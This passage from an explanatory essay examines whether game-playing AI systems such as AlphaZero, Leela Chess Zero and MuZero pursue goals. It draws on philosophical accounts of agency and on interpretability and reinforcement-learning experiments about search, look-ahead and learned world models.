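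The engineer has to make these changes inside the program. If tournament organisers announced that the loser would get the prize, a frozen AlphaZero would keep winning. By the causal definition, it adapts to changes in its built-in copy of the game but not to changes in parts of the world that the copy leaves out.

### What people decided about winning

People chose AlphaZero's scoring rule, and it differs slightly from an aim to win. AlphaZero maximises the expected outcome, with a draw worth 0, so a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who cared only about winning would prefer the gamble. Silver and colleagues also decided to score chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws.

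AlphaGo Zero used the Tromp-Taylor rules in training and in its search, because the usual human Go scoring rules don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories. Its tournament games used Chinese rules. The two sets of rules seldom produce different winners, but strictly, the program was playing for a Tromp-Taylor win, which its designers used as a stand-in for the victory they wanted.

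AlphaGo Zero's training also contained an outer selection loop. Periodically, a newly trained network played 400 games against the best one so far, and only if it won more than 55% of them did it start generating the training games. The designers also tuned the search settings for success in self-play. AlphaZero dropped these contests and used nearly the same search settings for all three games. It still became stronger than Stockfish after four hours of training, so selecting networks by their wins was evidently not essential.

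### The strength that search added

In 2017 Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo Zero depended on its search. They compared the Elo ratings of the full program, which searched for five seconds per move, and a player that made the network's most probable move without searching. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
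| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. But the network without search was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search, so much of what it takes to win was already in the network's weights.

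The two results support different answers to whether the search makes the program goal-directed. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on an AI safety forum, compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a huge table. They make identical moves, but only the first seems driven by a goal. The post relates this difference to psychologists' distinction between habit and goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing what a goal is worth and which actions lead to it. AlphaZero's search uses both kinds of knowledge. Rohin Shah, whose account of goal-directedness the post discusses, replied that AlphaZero seems fairly goal-directed even without its search, and that habit and goal-directedness lie on a smooth spectrum.

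The ratings support Shah if the test is success in ordinary games. But the search makes a difference to how the program responds to a new scoring rule, which the ratings don't measure because every game used the same rules.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

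The choice between moves A and B shows the appeal of this view. In the earlier game with a coin and a key, DQN takes the key because its estimate for the key is high, as a result of events during training. AlphaZero plays B because of the values of the positions in its search tree that B could lead to. If the search found a strong reply for the opponent, B's average value would fall and the program could switch to A before moving. This also answers the complaint that Butlin's earlier account puts the causes of an action too far in the past, at least for programs that search.

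Butlin's learning requirement excludes planners that search but never learned. Deep Blue, for example, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched vast numbers of positions but rated them by features that human experts had designed.

This requirement is hard to apply to computer chess. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish's designers set the weights of its hand-made features partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. KnightCap, an older program, learned its weights by a form of temporal-difference learning. All of these programs used the same general method of search, and any of them would play towards defeat if the sign of its evaluations were reversed. If acting for a reason means choosing a move because of where it leads, it is hard to see why it should matter where the evaluation came from.

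Where a program's evaluations come from matters more in deciding whose goal it pursues. Deep Blue's evaluations reflected chess experts' views on what makes a position good, while AlphaZero's came from games it played against itself. But in both cases, people wrote the rule that defines a win.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) leaves out the learning requirement and defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. By that definition Deep Blue should qualify along with AlphaZero, and the frozen DQN should not.

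In the more traditional belief–desire model, agents do what they believe will bring about what they desire. According to *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, Jebari and Lundborg start from this model to argue that AlphaZero can't become a general agent. The model fits the sign reversal well if we treat the value estimates as beliefs and the preference for high values as a desire. The engineer then reverses the desire without changing the beliefs. The desire is narrow, though, because it can only concern what is on the board.

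### A queen that comes out too early

Some tendencies of a chess program don't correspond to any number that an engineer could reverse. Dennett heard a designer criticise a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing written in the program amounted to a goal of bringing out the queen.

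Dennett judges the description by its usefulness. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are useful but asks what makes them true. He first sets aside a dull explanation, in which the program has a general rule such as "bring out the highest-rated piece" and constructs the goal about the queen while running. He then describes several ways the tendency could arise without any such goal.

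The program might bring its queen out too early because of the order in which it checks moves. It might check the weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. Its test for a good move might reward aggression, which suits the middle game. Few early moves would be aggressive enough to pass, so the program would turn to the queen much too soon.

The tendency could also depend on the opponents. Perhaps the program uses poor tactics to control the centre of the board, and good opponents respond so that only the queen can defend the program's knights. Cummins remarks that bringing out the queen is then the opponent's goal. Nobody could discover that goal by studying the program alone, just as nobody can work out where a set of directions leads without a map.

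Finally, the programmer might have written an instruction to bring out the queen early. Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes it should do so. The belief belongs to the programmer, and the program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A running system believes something only if it represents it, can reason from it and can revise it in the light of evidence.

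By this standard, AlphaZero has something like beliefs about its moves. It constructs the average for B while it runs, uses that average to decide where to search, and revises it after each visit. But it carries out the instruction to follow the highest score without representing that instruction anywhere. So AlphaZero may represent that a move is likely to win without representing that it ought to win.

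AlphaZero also has tendencies of the kind Dennett described. Silver and colleagues found that it sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage in several games against Stockfish. An opponent might do well to expect sacrifices, although nobody gave the program a rule favouring them. The intentional stance does not distinguish this tendency from the aim to win, since both help to predict the moves. Looking inside the program does, because it has a scoring rule for winning, with a sign that engineers can change, but no such rule for sacrificing.

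### Is the search part of the policy?

Sutton and Barto's textbook allows a policy to involve extensive computation, "such as a search process", so the whole process by which AlphaZero chooses a move can count as its policy. Its developers, Silver and colleagues, usually use "policy" only for the network's suggestions, but they also write of a "search policy", which is much stronger than the network's own policy and which the network learns to match.

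AlphaZero as a whole meets Turner's internal-planning criterion, which we can tell without examining the network because people programmed the search. Whether the network also plans within a single evaluation is a separate question. Calling both the whole system and the network "the policy" makes it easy to credit the network with planning that the search does.

A further difficulty is that the weights alone don't determine the policy. The same network can play move A after one simulation and move B after 800. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account by studying games that continue while the search runs. It defines the agent as a procedure that runs over time, rather than a function that returns its answer at once.

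Muppidi and colleagues used frozen planners in the style of AlphaZero to play versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. The network alone produces a move in about two milliseconds, and it controls the game while the search runs in the background for up to four frames. The program then makes the move the search found. A small extra network, trained by reinforcement learning, decides how long each search should last. The researchers also tested this network on the board games Hex and Go with a running clock. In all five games, it did better than any fixed search time.

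A mapping from positions to moves leaves out timing, which matters in these games because an excellent move can come too late to help. It is more informative to describe the running system, including its quick moves, its searched moves and the rule for choosing between them.

### Does AlphaZero optimise its reward?

Turner has also argued that reward shapes a trained system but is not generally what the system optimises. One critic objected that AlphaZero is a clear exception, and an important one, because future systems are likely to plan.

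Turner replied that AlphaZero is no exception. Its search relies on learned estimates, so the system may pursue whatever correlated with reward in training, which might be winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He would agree with the critic if AlphaZero's performance came mostly from searching on the reward itself.

The critic replied that, with unlimited time, the search tree would include every possible continuation and the rules would score every ending. Errors in the network's estimates would then not affect the result, so the critic saw the network as only a store of answers that saves the search some work. The critic also pointed out that programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, if that makes victory safer, and take big risks when they are behind, as one would expect if they pursue victory rather than a large margin or a high count of captured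 pieces.

For most of a game, Turner is closer to right about how much the reward itself contributes to AlphaZero's search. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, or 3.6 million in a minute. With 30 legal moves in each position, a complete tree five moves deep ends in about 24 million positions. The search is selective and goes much deeper along promising lines, but in an opening position almost all the values it passes back must be the network's estimates. Near the end of a game, more of these values come from the scoring rule, and the critic's description becomes accurate.

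The critic has a stronger case about the direction in which errors get corrected. If the network overrated captures, the search would sometimes find that a capture leads to a lost position, and would favour other moves. Training would also move the value estimates towards the results of games that the captures had failed to win. This correction reaches only the positions that come up in training or in the search, so it doesn't guarantee good estimates in very unusual positions.

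Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reward", because the same rule scores both the finished games from which the network learns and the endings that the search finds. A frozen AlphaZero pursues high scores for the endings in its search, as far as its time and its estimates allow. It does not pursue high scores in the training records. Its built-in copy of the game contains only positions and legal moves, so its search cannot find a way to alter those records.

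## Chess networks that play without search

AlphaZero plans because people programmed it to search. If the search is switched off and the engine always plays the move its network rates highest, any remaining planning must happen inside the network, where nobody deliberately put it. Researchers have looked for such planning in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) reports that a bot using only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

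The network they studied is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in 15 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads pass information between squares. After the last layer, a policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and a value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Neither head receives the other's output.

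Leela's developers trained this network on games that an earlier model had played with search. As in AlphaZero, the policy head learned to match the search's visit counts, and the value head learned to predict the games' results. The network's own moves had no effect on the games it learned from.

### Signs of looking ahead

In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

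Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They changed a detail of the position so that the knight move was no longer good and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the network then rated the knight move much lower, that square had held information the rating depended on. The rating fell most when they patched the altered square in an early layer, h4 in a middle layer, and g6 in a late layer.

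The same pattern appeared across about 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55. The researchers had chosen puzzles that a much smaller network failed, and alterations that hardly affected that network's choice, to exclude positions that a rule of thumb could handle.

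The network scores a move using only the move's starting and ending squares, so information about h4 has to reach one of them. One attention head often carries it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting one of this head's 4,096 numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

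Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which the earlier work had not done. It used 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the square of one line's first move made the network more likely to choose the other line, and patching the square of the third move often had the same effect. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could decode the seventh only poorly.

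In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of a newer Leela network most affected each of its two top-ranked moves in a given position. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to assess alternative moves largely separately.

The experiments give good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its present one, which is part of what Turner's internal-planning criterion requires. They don't show that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line and picks the line with the best result. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The attention head responds to certain patterns in the moves' destinations, whether they occur in moves one to three or moves three to five,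 and this finding fits either explanation.

The goal is harder to find than in AlphaZero, where reversing a sign in the search would make the program play to lose. Reversing the sign of Leela's value head would not change the policy head's choices.

### Solutions that vanish

A network can also look ahead, find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose after each layer by switching off everything the later layers would have added and passing the intermediate result to the policy head. The choices improve with depth, reaching an Elo rating of 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 in the complete network.

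In many puzzles, though, a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the final output ranks another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Among difficult positions chosen much as Jenner and colleagues had chosen theirs, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves after the correct earlier moves had been played, so the network could follow the winning line after the first move.

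About 46% of these puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, but in 68% the network's top move is a quiet one that neither captures nor gives check.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the look-ahead had failed there. They found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing the single number in the attention head affected the correct move more than zeroing the other 4,095 together. In 63.4%, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, replaced it.

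The replacements suggested a preference for safe play. To measure it, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas for king safety and threats from the chess engine Stockfish 8 to calculate how the moves favoured at each layer would change these quantities. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

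They then tested whether this shift caused the errors. Using positions from ordinary games, they computed a change to the network's internal numbers that would make it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then added that change at the second-to-last layer. The altered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had failed but failed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

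The experiment gives good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show how the network implements that preference. Changing the weight on some other chess concepts also helped, but less.

Lin and colleagues tested their newer network on a position where White could checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture a higher one. When the researchers removed one internal feature, which registers White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but it shows that a defensive detail that seems irrelevant can strongly affect the choice of move.

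### When the two outputs disagree

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player to move a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy head prefers. The value head makes these estimates in separate runs, in which the network receives the position after each move, so they are not evidence of a contradiction within a single run. Given the puzzle position itself, the value head also underestimates the winning chances, with estimates of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss.

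That low estimate is roughly what the policy head's own choices would earn. On average, the policy head gives the correct move a probability of 16.9%, and the value head puts the chance of winning after it at 75.7%. This contributes

$$0.169 \times 0.757 = 0.128$$

or 12.8 percentage points. The other legal moves add 10.2 points, for a total of 23.0%. The value head is therefore about right, if the player is someone who will probably overlook the winning move.

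A different player can use the same weights. It evaluates the position after each legal move with the value head and plays the move with the best estimate. According to Jenner and colleagues, this works better than playing the policy head's top-ranked move. In most of the forgotten puzzles, this second player would rate the solution above the first player's choice. A description of the network's goal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the network's outputs become moves.

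Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training had favored the wrong moves in the forgotten puzzles by running the search that the developers used to produce training targets. The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the solution, which was its most visited move in 99.4% of these puzzles. By the measure of error used in training, the second-to-last layer did better than the final output in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones. The final layer's changes evidently help in many positions but hurt in the forgotten puzzles, which probably never came up in training.

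The designers' aim of winning, the training target and the value head's later estimates all favour the solution. Only the policy head's final output favours the safe move. This caution is more simply explained as a habit that usually helps to win than as a goal the policy has acquired for itself. The researchers could steer the network towards or away from safety, but that doesn't show that safety is a goal, since they could compute a steering direction for almost any concept in Stockfish's formulas.

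A network that solves more puzzles may play worse chess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a released Leela network further on puzzles alone. It improved at tactics more than any other version they tried, but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Sandmann and colleagues tested their steering on puzzles, where the best move is unusually often a sacrifice, so the improvement may not carry over to whole games.

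Search removes most of the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela with different amounts of search on the forgotten puzzles and counted how often it played the first move of the solution. They compared the normal engine with one whose policy head took its input from the second-to-last layer.

| Search limit (positions) | Normal engine | Policy read one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
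| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The policy network's cautious suggestions delay the full engine, but the value estimates eventually outweigh them. If the full engine had a goal of safety that competed with winning, more search should not make it give up the safe moves so reliably. The preference for safety therefore describes the policy network better than it describes Leela as people normally run it, with search.

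### What a search leaves in the network

The policy head learns from a search, so changing the search during training can change how the network plays even if the reward stays the same. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this in *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) by training small AlphaZero-style programs on Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. They wrote tactical rules that recognised urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent about to win or rescuing stones that the opponent could capture next.

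In some training runs, these rules guided the search at the current position. "Soft" guidance raised the probabilities of urgent moves, and when a move was obligatory, "forced" guidance removed all the others. The rules were never part of the reward or the network's input. After training, the researchers tested how often each program made a necessary defensive move, with the guidance on or off. Ordinary search stayed on throughout, with 32 simulations per move.

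| Guidance in training | Guidance in the test | Go | Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Soft | Off | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Forced | Off | 33.8% | 26.3% |
| None | Forced | 99.4% | 100% |
| Forced | Forced | 99.6% | 100% |

The weights therefore retained some of the guided behaviour after the rules were removed, but not most of it, since the same programs defended almost perfectly when the researchers switched the rules back on. The networks learned about as much from soft guidance as from forced guidance, so the learning did not depend on removing the alternatives.

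With forced guidance, the network's own probability for correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24.0% in Go, but only from 2.5% to 3.4% in Gomoku. The search turned the small change in Gomoku into a much larger change in the moves played, so removing the search as well might have hidden most of the effect in that game.

The programs were weak, especially in Go, where each had trained on only about 1,300 games. In one Gomoku training run, forced guidance raised the defence rate by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar patterns, but by only 1.3 points on kinds of patterns absent from training. The hand-written rules handled 97.4% of the unfamiliar positions. The network seems to have learned reactions to particular shapes rather than the rules' purpose of defending when necessary.

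This complicates the question of whose goal a policy follows. The reward function was the same in all the runs, but people's views about good defence reached the network through the search. Someone who inspected only the reward and the finished network would see a tendency to defend but not the rules that produced it. Li and colleagues didn't determine how much of the effect came from copying the guided search's choices and how much came from the different positions reached in the guided games.

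### A player trained on an engine's evaluations

Butlin's imagined copy of DQN has a close counterpart in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer by supervised learning on Stockfish's evaluations. The network predicts how good each legal move is in the current position, and the program plays the move with the best evaluation. According to Miłosz and colleagues, it earned a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on Lichess, but 2,299 in a tournament against engines.

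The program copies evaluations, whereas Butlin's copy of DQN copied moves. People wrote the rule that turns those evaluations into moves. As with DQN and AlphaZero, an engineer could therefore make the program play to lose by having it choose the move with the worst evaluation.

By the instrumental view, the program isn't an agent, because it learned from evaluations that Stockfish had already supplied and its training didn't depend on the results of its own moves.

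The network isn't an agent by the causal definition either. Once frozen, it would keep choosing the same moves if the rules of chess changed. During training it would adapt to different labels, as an image classifier does, but the labels would not change just because its moves had different effects. Someone would have to adapt Stockfish to the new rules and produce new evaluations.

The answer is less definite under Turner's criterion. The program assigns a value to every legal move and picks the highest, as DQN does. That rule involves no planning, but it is not known whether the network looks ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues think it might, because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength, but their experiments were on Leela.

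The intentional stance treats the program as a player that wants to win, because this predicts most of its moves. The prediction is the same whether the evaluations came from Stockfish or from the program's own games.

Despite its connection with AlphaZero, Leela's policy network resembles the supervised player in that it learned from games another system had played. On the instrumental view, it therefore has a weak claim to be an agent, even though there is evidence that it looks ahead. Both networks show that a network can play strongly without search even if it never learned from the consequences of its own moves.

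Miłosz and colleagues have since added that kind of learning to a newer Leela network. The network played against itself without search, and training made it more likely to choose moves that led to better positions, as judged by value estimates tied to game results. After about 2,000 updates, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. On the instrumental view, this is the beginning of a change from a copied player to an agent, though an opponent would have trouble telling the network from its earlier version.

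## MuZero and planning with a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses a simulator of each game that programmers supplied. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, searches in much the same way but learns its own model of the game from experience. It can therefore play Atari games in addition to chess, Go and shogi. Its search relies on predictions of reward, which can be wrong, because it contains no rule for what counts as winning.

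### Three learned functions

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) defines the model with three functions. Neural networks compute all three, and training adjusts their weights $\theta$ together.

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

First, the representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a set of numbers called a hidden state. Only this step uses real observations. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$, like AlphaZero's network, gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the value. The superscript $k$ counts imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the hidden state after three imagined actions.

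MuZero runs a tree search like AlphaZero's over these hidden states. When the search reaches a new one after $l$ imagined actions, it passes back an estimate of the return:

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

Every reward and value in this sum is a prediction.

To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the actions into $g$ for $K = 5$ steps, and compares its predictions with the record:

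$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ \ell_{\text{policy}}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell_{\text{reward}}(u_{t+k}, r^k) \right] + c \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the observed reward. The visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the last term are the same as in AlphaZero's loss. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the reward over the next few steps plus a value estimate from a later search.

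No term in this formula compares a hidden state with the real position. Hidden states can contain anything that helps predict reward, value and policy, and can leave out the rest of the screen.

### What the search no longer contains

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and score finished games. MuZero's search excludes illegal moves only at the current position. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves and continue past the end of a game, where the network is supposed to keep predicting the same result.

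MuZero loses surprisingly little by planning with a learned model instead of a perfect simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, its search performed about as well as one with a perfect simulator even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches during training.

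An engineer could still make MuZero play to lose by reversing the sign of every predicted reward and value. But the engineer made AlphaZero pursue stalemate by editing its scoring rule. MuZero has no such rule, so to make it pursue stalemate, the engineer would have to retrain the network or find out how its hidden states represent stalemate, if they do.

### A lever that stops paying

Suppose MuZero starts each episode in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a lever that gives a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a button that gives a reward of 0.5. Using either one ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. MuZero trains here until its predictions are accurate, and then the engineers freeze its weights. The next day the lever stops giving a reward, though it looks the same.

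In this simplified example, the search compares the two complete plans. MuZero's estimate for going left and pulling the lever is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

| Plan | Frozen MuZero's estimate | Estimate with the new scoring rule | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and pull the lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right and press the button | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Choice | Left | Right | |

MuZero goes left and earns nothing, and it will do the same in every later episode. More search wouldn't help, because every imagined pull produces the same prediction of 1. A program that searches with the actual payment rule changes its choice as soon as it receives the new version.

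Even that program's choice depends on how far it searches. If it searched only one step ahead and relied on an old value estimate for the lever room, it would still rate the left door at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The new rule affects its choice only if the search reaches the lever.

MuZero might not detect the missing reward. In Atari games, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, without the rewards. If a score on the screen failed to rise, the pixels would show this, but the network would respond only if it had learned to do so in training.

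The frozen program meets Turner's internal-planning criterion, at least if a predicted reward counts as a represented goal, because people programmed it to search for actions with a high predicted return. On Butlin's account it even pulls the lever for a reason, though the reason is out of date. But it fails the test for the causal definition, because its policy stays the same when pulling the lever no longer has the effect that made it worthwhile. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says MuZero plans at decision time and gives quick adaptation as a main advantage of such planning when the model is accurate, but the frozen program's model was accurate only until the lever changed.

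### Learning about the change

With learning switched on, the predicted reward would fall each time the lever gave none. If each pull moved the prediction a tenth of the way towards the actual reward, as with the mouse on the ice, the program would switch to the button after seven pulls. In practice MuZero trains on stored games, and old games in which the lever gave a reward would probably delay the switch.

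van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, ran a similar experiment. They used Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and gave it two places to finish. Reaching the top paid 4, and coming nearly to rest at the bottom paid 2. After MuZero had learned to head for the top, the researchers cut the reward there to 1 and trained the program only near the top, where the car couldn't avoid finishing. They then started the car between the two places and tested whether it headed for the bottom.

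An ideal planner would adapt immediately, since only one fact about the world has changed and the planner has already observed the change. The researchers counted the further training steps each program needed, weighting each step by the share of test runs that still went wrong. MuZero's total was about 2,240 with the best settings and over 6,000 with the worst, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. On a small grid, a simple planner that stored its model in a table scored 0.

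The design comes from neuroscience. According to *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), researchers there use such tests to tell model-based from model-free behaviour in rodents and humans. But *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) warns that the score shows little about model-based learning beyond whether a program adapts fully. MuZero's score therefore shows that it didn't adapt fully, but not that it is close to being an ideal planner.

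One possible explanation is that MuZero's value estimates assume its usual behaviour. In the grid, van Seijen and colleagues tried models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead. The longer predictions also assumed the program's usual behaviour. The scores were 1,680, 24,870 and 34,770, respectively. Similarly, in the hall, MuZero might learn that the lever gives no reward and still have a high value estimate for the room that contains it.

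### Decoding the hidden states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on small-board Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder that turned hidden states back into pictures. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were still accurate after a few imagined moves but blurred after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, and often lost small moving objects such as the ball. Training the decoder also affected the hidden states, so those of ordinary MuZero may retain less information about the board or screen, although adding the decoder didn't change playing strength much overall.

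In one branch of a decoded Gomoku search tree, a stone was placed on an occupied point. In another branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The value estimate still favoured Black, and in a larger test such estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The search had no rule that a finished game stays finished, but the network had learned something that worked like this rule.

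Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because the search averages many value estimates. In Go, the estimates for imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average was closer to the truth than a single estimate. But with thousands of simulations per move, play got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, though it kept improving in Go and Gomoku. Averaging also can't correct the lever prediction, because it is too high by 1 every time.

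Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the family of losses that includes MuZero's doesn't always lead to the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) let one imagined step cover up to three real actions, which moved the model further from a step-by-step copy of the game. The average score on 26 Atari games rose from 923% to 1,054% on a scale based on human performance. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two models of a different type, which simulate the game's dynamics. Simple probes could read object positions and scores from the models' internal numbers, and shifting those numbers changed the models' predictions accordingly. An engineer might be able to correct such a model by hand after the world changes,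 but nobody has shown that this would work for MuZero's reward predictions.

### Where the model is accurate

A program can plan a better policy than its current one only if its model is accurate about behaviour it hasn't tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's models for this accuracy, using 30 MuZero programs each for Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. The researchers fed sequences of actions into each model, added up the predicted rewards, and compared the totals with the rewards that the same actions earned in the real environment.

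Predictions over one or two steps were very accurate, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for MuZero's usual behaviour. The researchers then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same programs learned later.

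He and colleagues next tested how well the model alone supports planning. They replaced the value estimates in the search with random play inside the model, and in some runs they also removed the policy network's suggestions. Without the suggestions, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With them, it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but much less than planning with the true rules did. Besides saving time, the suggestions seem to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is reliable.

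MuZero plans more conservatively than its algorithm might suggest. Its search could in principle find a strategy unlike anything in its training, but its learned model is least accurate about such strategies.

### Search in training and at the moment of choice

MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied these uses separately on eight tasks, including Go, Atari games, a box-pushing puzzle and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

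| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training. In a separate comparison of trained programs, turning on search added a median of 7.4 percentage points. Search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, the jointed-arm task, but made little difference in most other tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues had likewise found that MuZero played Atari well when it followed its policy network without search. Jinke He and colleagues saw a larger benefit from search in their three environments, so the benefit varies with the task.

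When Hamrick and colleagues let the trained programs search with the real simulator instead of their learned model, the median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about 2 points. When they replaced the tree search with one that tried every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with the simulator. The value estimates were unreliable for actions to which the policy network gave low probability, and this search used those estimates without discounting them.

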